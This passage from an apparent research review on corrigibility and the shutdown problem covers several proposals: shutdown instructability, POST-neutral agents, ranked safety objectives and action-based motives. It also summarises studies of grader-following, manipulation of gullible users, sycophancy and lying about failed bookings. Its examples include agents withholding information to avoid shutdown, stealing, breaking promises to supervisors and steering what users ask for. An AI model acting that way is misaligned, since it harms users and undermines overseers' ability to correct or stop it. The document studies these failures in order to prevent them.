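The method also assumes that the agent follows *causal decision theory*, so it evaluates an action only by what the action causes. One reader of Hudson's post objected that language models can choose to reason in other ways. An agent that treated its choices at different times as a single plan might give up immediate reward for that plan, and the short horizon in step 3 would then not stop it from protecting its goal. Hudson replied that training would probably select against such reasoning and that designers could also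 train against it explicitly, but he was concerned that this would not be robust.

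## What if the agent is not a plain utility maximiser?

The altered objectives change what an agent gets credit for, but the agent still does whatever has the highest expected utility. A designer can instead build an agent that doesn't follow this rule. Such an agent could treat some limits as absolute, have no preference between certain outcomes, rank deference above its task, or judge actions by the kind of action they are rather than by their consequences.

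A rule against slanted messages is a useful test of these designs, because someone has to decide which messages are slanted. Suppose the assistant now has four messages to choose from. The neutral one leads 40% of users to order A, and an honest warning about its record at B leads 70% to do so. A one-sided message, which truthfully praises the assistant's work on A and leaves out B, leads 75% to order A. A message with a false claim in it leads 80% to order A. The assistant's expected utility is 6.6, 7.8, 8.0 and 8.2 respectively. If it does as well as it can within the rule, the result depends on the definition:

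| The rule forbids a message if | Messages it allows | Best allowed message |
|---|---|---|
| it contains a false sentence | neutral, warning, one-sided | one-sided (8.0) |
| it changes what users order | neutral | neutral (6.6) |
| users would object to it if they knew what the assistant knows | neutral, warning | warning (7.8) |

Most users would probably choose the last definition, but a designer can't apply it without knowing what users would object to.

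### Limits the agent cannot trade away

Carey and Everitt's proposed standard for safe shutdown, *shutdown instructability*, sets limits of this kind. The agent must obey shutdown requests and keep the human vigilant enough to make one whenever continuing looks worse than stopping. It must also be cautious, which means that the human's expected utility if the agent shuts down is at least zero, the neutral level. The last two conditions refer to the human's utility, which may differ from what the agent maximises.

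An agent that meets all three conditions never leaves the human below the neutral level of zero on average. To prove this, we sort situations by what the human can see. Where continuing is worse than stopping, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets the value of stopping. Everywhere else, the human gets at least that much. The average is therefore no lower than if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would average at least zero.

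Suppose letting the agent continue is worth 6 to the human in one situation and −4 in another, both situations are equally likely, and stopping it is worth 0 in both. A vigilant human who can tell them apart stops the agent in the bad situation and gets 3 on average. Without caution, an agent that had made itself indispensable could still do harm. If stopping it was worth −10 and letting it continue was worth −5, a vigilant human would let it continue and lose 5.

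The guarantee sets only a minimum, so the agent can still influence the human. If the agent hides which situation has arisen, the human expects 1 from continuing and 0 from stopping, so they let it continue. Their average falls from 3 to 1, but they still count as vigilant because vigilance is defined relative to the information they have. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information, but their definition appears to allow this case. A human who always requests shutdown also counts as vigilant, so an agent could meet the condition by frightening people into always doing so.

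Carey and Everitt also connect their standard to *non-obstruction*, Alexander Turner's test of whether people would still be in control if they changed their minds. An agent is non-obstructive for a set of possible changes in the human's values and behaviour if, after each change, having the agent is at least as good for the human as shutting it down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that leaves the human's vigilance intact.

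One direction of the equivalence follows as before, because a vigilant human with new values stops an obedient agent wherever continuing would be worse by those values. For the other direction, if the agent sometimes disobeys or lets the human's vigilance lapse, Carey and Everitt construct a change of values that makes this failure as bad as they like. The equivalence does not require caution, so an agent that has made itself indispensable can still be non-obstructive.

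An agent can serve its user well without being under the user's control. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It shuts down whenever the user would be better off without it. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would leave them with a utility of −1, compared with 0 if it shut down.

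To produce agents that meet the standard, Carey and Everitt propose *constrained optimisation*. The designer picks any utility function, and the agent maximises it using only policies that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution, so no amount of utility can make up for breaking a constraint. If any policy satisfies all three, the method returns one by construction.

A constraint that forbids objectionable messages leads the two-task assistant to send the honest warning. The assistant still has a reason to influence the order, because every extra ten percentage points of orders for A is still worth 0.4. It looks for the most persuasive message that the constraint allows, so any mistake in the definition of "objectionable" matters. If an overseer decides case by case what users would object to, the assistant also has a reason to influence the overseer, because getting the one-sided message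 approved is worth 0.2 per order.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function. A designer who had that function could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. Corrigibility is meant to protect people when the designer gets the utility function wrong.

Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the human, or the agent could learn to explain its consequences, which would help the human stay vigilant. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution. The theorem requires vigilance with probability 1, and it is an open question whether such methods come close enough. Even obedience, which doesn't depend on human values, requires a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power isn't enough if the agent has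 handed its work to other agents, and it could be dangerous if the agent runs an electricity network.

### Preferences with gaps

An agent could also have no preference about which instruction it gets. Two of Thornley's three theorems assume that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to violate this assumption. He calls a possible life of the agent, up to its shutdown, a *trajectory*, and names his condition *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). It has two parts:

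1. For many pairs of equally long trajectories, the agent prefers one to the other.
2. When two trajectories differ in length, it never prefers either.

Here, preferring X to Y means reliably choosing X over Y, and having no preference means choosing between them at random. Thornley compares this to someone who might pick either pistachio or mint ice cream, and might still pick either after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint. But they always pick mint with chips over plain mint. Someone exactly indifferent between pistachio and mint would always pick the mint once it improved. A POST agent won't prefer a long trajectory to a short one, however much the long one is improved.

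Real agents rarely choose how long they will run, because almost any action leaves some chance of each length. Thornley therefore adds a condition he expects competent agents to meet, which is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, someone with no preference between the flavours on a prize wheel has no reason to bribe the person spinning it. Together with an extension of POST to uncertain prospects, this condition implies *Neutrality*, which means roughly that the agent never gives anything up to change the chances of different trajectory lengths.

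In one example, an agent wants only paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of stopping early with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of stopping late with 3, an average of 1.2. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip in each case but reverses the chances, so it has a 10% chance of stopping early with none and a 90% chance of stopping late with 2, an average of 1.8. An expected utility maximiser therefore resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each stopping time, and it allows shutdown because that gives it one more paperclip whether it stops early or late.

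A stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, lets the agent trade a loss at one length against a gain at another, so it can make long-term investments. The agent adds up its expected utilities given each length, ignoring how likely its actions make each length. It then behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down, much as a causally indifferent agent does.

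Thornley notes that the same approach could work wherever a designer wants preferences within contexts but not between them. For the two-task assistant, each order can be a context. Suppose slanting its message lowers the assistant's utility by 0.1. If the order is for A, the neutral message gives a utility of 9 and the slanted one 8.9. If the order is for B, the utilities are 5 and 4.9. The neutral message is better under either order, so the assistant sends it, although slanting would raise its expected utility by 1.5 after subtracting the 0.1.

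Here the assistant has no reason to influence the order, so the definition of "slanted" matters less. A small penalty for anything that looks slanted is enough to stop the slanting, and the assistant gains nothing by finding persuasive messages that the penalty doesn't cover. Without a penalty, the assistant has no preference between slanted and neutral messages that take equal effort, so it may slant at random. If slanting saves effort, it will slant every time. The assistant can also still influence the order as a side effect, as it can under the indifference methods.

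Thornley thinks POST has an advantage over training an agent to dislike resisting shutdown, because it depends on trajectory lengths, which are much easier to observe than resistance. Avoiding early shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying the user doesn't, and an agent can't learn the difference without learning a good deal about what people want. He proposes POST as a third line of defence, in case designers fail both to align an agent's goals and to make it reliably averse to resistance.

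### Objections to neutral agents

A neutral agent can still gain by changing *when* it gets each outcome. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent will soon learn whether its prospects are good or bad. Before it learns this, it can build a robot that will delay shutdown only if they are good. The robot leaves the agent's expected utility given early shutdown at 2 but raises its expected utility given late shutdown from 2.5 to about 3.3, so the agent builds it. Thornley replies that the agent must be able to commit itself in advance, and that the incentive would disappear if making the commitment reduced its expected utility enough.

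The same problem arises with instructions. The earlier message that discourages users with a hard version of A from ordering it raises the value of an order for A from 9 to 10 and leaves the value of an order for B at 5, so the neutral assistant sends it. As with recalculated compensation, this happens because the assistant values each order *given* that it arrives, instead of as if someone else had set it.

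Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 legally, with a 1% chance of an early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it avoids an early shutdown, it earns another $100. Earning the money legally yields $100 on average and stealing only $3, but stealing yields $1 more at each trajectory length, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley answers that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. That answer is reasonable for mistakes that people notice and can survive.

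A neutral agent also wouldn't give up anything to bring about a shutdown for the sake of the shutdown itself, even if people ought to want it. Thorstad omits the usual ban on causing shutdown requests from his version of the problem, because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. He also argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance considerably, and that knowing more about how far and why agents resist shutdown would help to show whether this loss is justified.

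Others might also exploit gaps in an agent's preferences by offering it a series of trades that leave it worse off, which would give it a reason to fill the gaps. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. The case is harder if the agent builds helpers. Exact copies of itself would also be neutral, but POST doesn't prevent the agent from building a helper that isn't neutral if this helps it at every trajectory length.

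### Training for neutrality

Researchers have begun to train agents this way. They reduce an agent's reward for choosing a trajectory length it has already chosen often, and they hide its earlier choices from it. The agent then gets the most reward by choosing a length at random and performing as well as it can within that length. Thornley et al. showed in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* that simple agents on small grids could learn to do this.

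In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested neural-network agents in grid worlds and two small language models on tasks they had not seen in training. The grid agents could press a button to delay shutdown while they collected coins. On a scale where 1 means an even split between run lengths, they scored 0.75 with one learning algorithm and 0.77 with the other. They also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length than conventionally trained agents, by 11% and 18%. This doesn't show that they would collect more coins overall, because the measure doesn't count any gain from choosing a longer run.

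The researchers trained the language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions with known trajectory lengths. They then gave the models 500 questions of a different kind that let them change the chances of an early shutdown. Changing those chances raised the expected score but lowered the score at every trajectory length, so a neutral agent would never do it.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
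|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions where influencing it was the most likely answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The test closest to the question of instructions is an earlier one, in which a different Llama model could influence a human overseer. Training reduced how often it did so from 91%, but only to 47%.

The results suggest that neutrality can carry over to new kinds of choice, but the models may not have learned exactly the intended condition. The trained Llama model was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so gave it a better score at every length, so it may have learned something closer to "leave shutdown alone". Cullen and colleagues also acknowledge that training an agent to satisfy POST robustly could be as hard as aligning its goals, in which case POST would be a poor backup.

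### Ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks deference above the task instead of trying to remove the agent's preferences. The agent's objective has five components, in this order:

1. *Deference*: it gets +1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: it loses utility if it changes the chance that the off switch works.
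3. *Truthfulness*: it gets +1 if every sentence it sends is true and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: it loses utility for changing how well a range of other goals could be met.
5. *Task*: it gets the ordinary reward for useful work.

Nayebi calls this order lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. But in the theorems, the agent maximises a weighted sum of the five components, and the gaps between the weights are meant to stop a gain on a lower component from making up for a loss on a higher one. The agent is therefore still an expected utility maximiser, and the design works by making forbidden influence lose the agent more utility than it gains.

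Nayebi proves that in a single-round off-switch game with messages, the best assistant always waits, leaves the switch working and tells the truth, then does the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds whatever the human and assistant each know, and even if the human makes mistakes, because the reward for deference depends only on waiting. But waiting can lower the average payoff, which falls from 1.75 to 1 in Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example if the assistant always asks and can't tell the user which type of code it has.

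Nayebi also proves that deference alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome. To show that the human ends up no worse than the neutral level, he assumes vigilance and caution, two conditions that Carey and Everitt found hard to ensure. Because he assumes vigilance, his result can't show that the agent's messages will preserve it.

In the two-task example, the assistant can still influence the human without lying. The truthfulness component checks sentences one at a time, so the neutral message, the honest warning and the one-sided message all score +1. Unless another component scores them differently, the assistant picks the one-sided message for its expected payment of 8.0. The designer could count a changed order as impact, but this would penalise the honest warning too. Whether a sentence is a lie depends on the facts, so no human judge is needed, but no component covers what the assistant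 leaves out.

Uncertainty may also lead the assistant to risk a false claim. Suppose the weight on truthfulness is 21 and the weight on payments, which never exceed 10, is 1. These weights can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. A false sentence lowers the score by 42, more than any payment could make up for. But if the assistant thinks a persuasive claim has a 3% chance of being false, it expects to lose only 1.26 by making it. If the claim brings as many orders for A as the original slanted message, the assistant gains 1.6, so it makes the claim.

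Under a strict dictionary ordering, avoiding even a tiny chance of falsehood would matter more than any gain. The assistant would say only what it was certain of, and might withhold a useful warning about B. A designer has to choose between giving honesty a weight that other gains can sometimes outweigh and giving it absolute priority, which can make the assistant almost silent.

Nayebi allows for an agent that has learned its objective slightly wrong or plans slightly badly. Its chance of failure in a single round is at most a constant times the size of the error, and this constant is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. He extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. But he also proves that if attackers can modify the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever violate its safety conditions, although checks over a limited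 period are feasible.

### Motives about actions rather than results

An instruction-following agent could judge each available action by whether it follows the instructions, without trying to bring about as much obedience as possible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests this approach in an essay criticising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The agent rejects any action that doesn't follow the instructions. It should follow an instruction now even if this leads to its shutdown and so prevents it from following any more.

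He compares this to a person who refuses to lie. Someone who wanted to minimise lying would tell one lie today to avoid telling five tomorrow, but someone who refuses to lie would not. Likewise, an assistant that wanted to send as few slanted messages as possible might slant one now to persuade its user to install a filter, but an assistant that treats slanting as forbidden would not.

Carlsmith thinks some of the corrigibility work that builds on Yudkowsky's has focused too narrowly on agents that maximise one consistent utility function over time. We could describe his agent as having a utility function at each moment, but the function would keep changing, because each day it would count only that day's lies. Some researchers argue that capable agents will avoid such patterns because others could exploit them. Carlsmith doubts that the arguments show this, and thinks the losses from exploitation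 might be too small to matter much in practice.

If the two-task assistant cares only about whether its actions follow instructions, it has no reason to prefer an order for A, and so no reason to influence the order. Before the order arrives, there may be no instruction about which message to send, so either is acceptable. But the assistant also has no reason to repair a broken order form or warn users about B unless someone has told it to, because following each instruction as it comes doesn't require preserving people's ability to give the next one.

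The incentive returns if the instruction sets a goal. Suppose the assistant's owner tells it to complete as many orders as possible this month. Slanting raises the expected share of completed orders from 66% to 82%, so it helps the assistant do what its owner asked. Carlsmith accepts that people will want AI systems to pursue long-term results like this. He argues that such a system would pursue the goal only because that is what following the instruction consists of, and that other instructions could still limit how it pursues the goal.

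The owner could therefore add, "and don't send slanted messages". The assistant then checks whether each message helps to complete orders and whether it is slanted. This gives it a reason to look for persuasive messages that it doesn't quite count as slanted, or to hire a copywriter to write the messages instead. Carlsmith discusses this as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which an agent that can't take one harmful route to its goal takes the closest one still open. The worry is greatest when an agent has many such routes, so he also wants to limit its options.

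In this design, the assistant decides what counts as slanted using whatever concept it acquired in training, which may differ from a human one. Carlsmith argues that the two don't have to match in every case, as long as the system behaves safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. He is somewhat reassured by how well current systems extend helpful behaviour to new situations. But he also thinks it is harder for people to predict how a system will apply unfamiliar concepts, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to stop smarter-than-human systems from seeking power.

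## Do trained AI systems try to influence what they are told to do?

Control incentives describe optimal policies, but trained networks are rarely optimal. Training starts with a network that already tends to behave in certain ways, shifts it towards behaviour that earned more reward, and stops when further gains are too small or require too much compute. Training may never find the most rewarding behaviour, and the network may not be pursuing reward at all.

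### Why a trained network may ignore the incentive

A network has to try a behaviour before training can reward it. Suppose a single adjustable number sets q, the share of the two-task assistant's messages that are slanted, and training nudges that number in whichever direction raises the average payment. This is the simplest case of a *policy-gradient* method, a common kind of reinforcement learning. With small steps, q grows at a rate proportional to

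1.6 × q² × (1 − q)².

The 1.6 is the gain from slanting, and halving it doubles the time the assistant takes to learn to slant. The starting value of q matters far more. An assistant that starts by slanting one message in a thousand needs about 76 times as much training to reach one in two as an assistant that starts at one in ten. An assistant that never slants a message never learns to do so. Safety training that makes slanted messages rare can therefore delay the incentive's effect for a long time without removing the incentive.

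A network that learns to influence its instructions may still not have reward as its goal. Alexander Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training need not produce a "reward optimizer", which he defines as an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. He expects policy-gradient training not to produce such agents, because reward only strengthens the computations that came before it and doesn't give the network the goal of getting more reward.

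The same training could produce three kinds of assistant. One pursues the payment, another wants users to order A, and a third has a habit of writing warmly about A. All three send slanted messages and earn 8.2. If Turner is right, training is unlikely to produce the first kind, but the other two would still send users slanted messages. His argument matters more for predicting how an assistant would respond to a change in the payments. If the designer doubled the payment for B and told the assistant, only the kind that pursues the payment would have a reason to stop promoting A.

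Not everyone accepts the argument. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. One reason is that a simple training method can produce a network that does its own planning or learning, and this inner process may optimize for reward. Language models also learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency to reason about them.

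More training could then bring a network closer to the optimal policy, because working out what the grader wants and supplying it helps on almost all jobs, while a habit of praising task A helps on only one kind.

### Do models learn to follow the grader?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model served their grader or their developer. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A model that serves its grader behaves identically to one that serves its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the two conflicted. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the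 task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. This is how often the copies broke the promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
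| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify a report. Another version used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law. The models' choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more suggestible.

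This supports the reply to Turner, although it does not show a reward optimizer in his sense. The models changed their behaviour to suit the grader, but nobody offered them reward without a completed task. The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and we can infer little from it about the version of o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. Evidence from newer models also supports the reply. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor reading the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading.

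The experiment measured how strongly the grader's approval influenced the models' behavior. The models could affect whether the grader approved, but they had no opportunity to change what anyone asked them to do.

### Influence on approval

A system can influence a person's *approval* (how they rate its work), their *preferences* or beliefs, or the *instruction* they give. One message can affect all of these, but a study that measures one may reveal little about the others. For example, a user might give a flattering assistant the highest rating and still give it the same instruction they had planned to give.

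Most of the evidence concerns approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth and away from the worst-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process. They used four settings:

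| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do | What it influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user is struggling with a problem such as drinking or theft | Encourage the behaviour | Approval |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking | Approval, and possibly the instruction |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks | The user's choice, and through it approval |
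| Politics | A user asks a politically loaded question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | Approval |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had rarely shown it outside the advice setting. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, learned it too. Short-horizon training would not have helped in the therapy and politics settings, because each conversation had only one exchange.

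Real users would not all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also included users who rated it poorly in the therapy setting. They described the easily influenced users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the model learned to give those users harmful advice and behaved appropriately with the rest. A tester who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with an easily influenced user.

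The model learned to target easily influenced users even without being told who was gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, their profiles differed only in whether they liked red or blue, and the model learned to target the easily influenced ones faster than before. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily influenced users and 20% of conversations with the others.

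Two remedies had mixed results. The first was to add ordinary safety examples to each round of training. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was.

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and filter out those it judged harmful before training. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, which often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed many subtler cases.

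The researchers also let one trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely mentioned any other motive. This fits Turner's view that reward shapes behaviour without becoming the goal. But written reasoning can differ from the process that produces a reply, so it is weak evidence about what the model was pursuing.

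These users were simulated, and some settings were deliberately artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users in the advice setting always enjoyed the harmful activity. The results show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so with real people.

A milder version reached users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*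 (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of signal. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested for flattery, and OpenAI went ahead with the update. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

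This happened by accident, and OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. It is still useful evidence that rewarding a model for approval can have this effect outside a simulation. The account doesn't mention any measurement of whether the model changed what users asked it to do.

### Influence on beliefs and preferences

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of manipulation, measured changes in people's views and choices. It reports nine experiments run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they gave their view again and could act on it, for instance by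 signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

Gemini always had a hidden goal of moving the participant towards one option. In one condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. An automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of Gemini's replies about public policy in the first condition and 8.8% in the second.

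On public policy, Gemini changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did, both when it was explicitly told to manipulate them and when it had only the hidden goal. The difference between these two conditions was not significant. More manipulation did not clearly lead to more influence, so a reason to influence people need not be a reason to manipulate them. The results were different for health supplements, where explicit instructions to manipulate made people more likely to switch sides, while Gemini with only the hidden goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening existing views.

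The study supports premise 2 of the impossibility argument, that the system has some option that changes what people choose. It doesn't test whether a system would develop the goal of changing their choices, because Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini that goal. Gemini also had no later task that a participant's choice could make easier.

### Influence on the instruction

Few studies have directly tested whether a trained system steers its own instructions. The closest result comes from Williams and colleagues' booking setting. When the booking tool failed, the model sometimes cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If the user gives up the trip, they no longer want the booking that the model failed to make.

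This became more prominent when the researchers filtered out lies about successful bookings, and the rule for the gain from influence suggests why. While the booking request stood, the model could lie, which got a good rating, or admit the failure, which usually got a bad one. Filtering out the lies lowered the value the model could attain under that request. The value of a withdrawn request stayed the same, so this safeguard against lying may have increased the model's incentive to get the user to withdraw the request.

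That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The tool never worked, so the experiment couldn't compare these users with users whose requests the model could have carried out. The reward was the user's rating rather than a completed booking. The failed tool also returned a message instructing the model not to suggest booking after an error, which may have encouraged it to talk users out of their plans. That message appeared with and without the filter, so it doesn't explain the change, but it makes the behaviour look less like something the model discovered on its own.

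*UserLM-R1* (2026) tests how well a simulated user resists manipulation. It includes 220 test conversations in which an agent uses tactics such as false urgency to push the user into abandoning their goals or accepting a worse deal. Because the agent's role is to push the user, the test doesn't show whether an agent would start doing so because some instructions give it higher utility than others.

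### A test that would settle it

A direct test would vary how much each instruction is worth to the system and keep everything else the same. Researchers could build the two-task example with a real language model and simulated users. The model would earn nothing for the user's rating, because a reward for approval would give it a separate reason to please people. The researchers would set the success rates by giving the model better or worse tools for each job, and would train separate copies in each version:

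| Version | Success at A | Success at B | V(A) − V(B) | Gain from slanting towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Small gap | 90% | 70% | 2 | 0.8 |
| Original | 90% | 50% | 4 | 1.6 |
| Reversed | 50% | 90% | −4 | −1.6 |

If the incentive shapes behaviour, copies trained with a larger gap should bring in more orders for A, and copies trained on the reversed version should bring in more orders for B. If all the copies favour A equally, the cause is probably a habit from earlier training or something about the jobs. Another group would train with the original success rates, but a computer would replace each order with a random one before work began. This group's messages can't affect its reward by changing the order, so any slant it develops must have another cause.

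The main measurement should be what people tell the system to do, rather than how manipulative a judge finds its messages. After training, the researchers would freeze each copy and show its messages to both human participants and simulated users, since a simulated user may be much easier or harder to persuade than a person.

More orders for the easier job could also be a sign of good advice. To distinguish good advice from slanted advice, the researchers would show another group of participants both success rates as plain numbers before they order. Suppose 70% of this group order A in the original version. A trained assistant that raises orders for A from 40% to 70% may only be telling people what they would want to know. If it raises them to 80%, it is getting some people to order a job they would not have chosen if they had seen the success rates. At the usual statistical standards, telling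 70% from 80% takes about 290 people per group, compared with about 20 to tell 40% from 80%. The researchers would also need several training runs for each version, because an assistant might learn to slant its advice by chance in a single run.

A second stage would test what the trained assistant is pursuing. Using the method of Højmark and colleagues, the researchers could take two copies of an assistant trained on the original version and give them invented documents. One copy would learn that it still does better at A, and the other that it now does better at B. Neither would receive any further reward. An assistant that steers users to complete more jobs should start to promote B once it believes B is easier, while one with a habit of praising A should keep praising A. The researchers would first have to check that each copy believed its documents, for example by letting it choose a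 job for itself.

A finding of no steering would be the hardest to interpret, because it could mean either that trained models don't respond to this incentive or that the model almost never wrote slanted messages and so had no chance to learn that they increase its reward. To tell these apart, the researchers should measure how much the starting model's messages vary in their effect on orders, and repeat the main measurement at several points during training. If the effect of the gap grows over time, more training would probably produce more steering. If the effect stays at zero even for a model that often wrote slanted messages at the start, that would be good evidence against applying the theorem to models trained this way.
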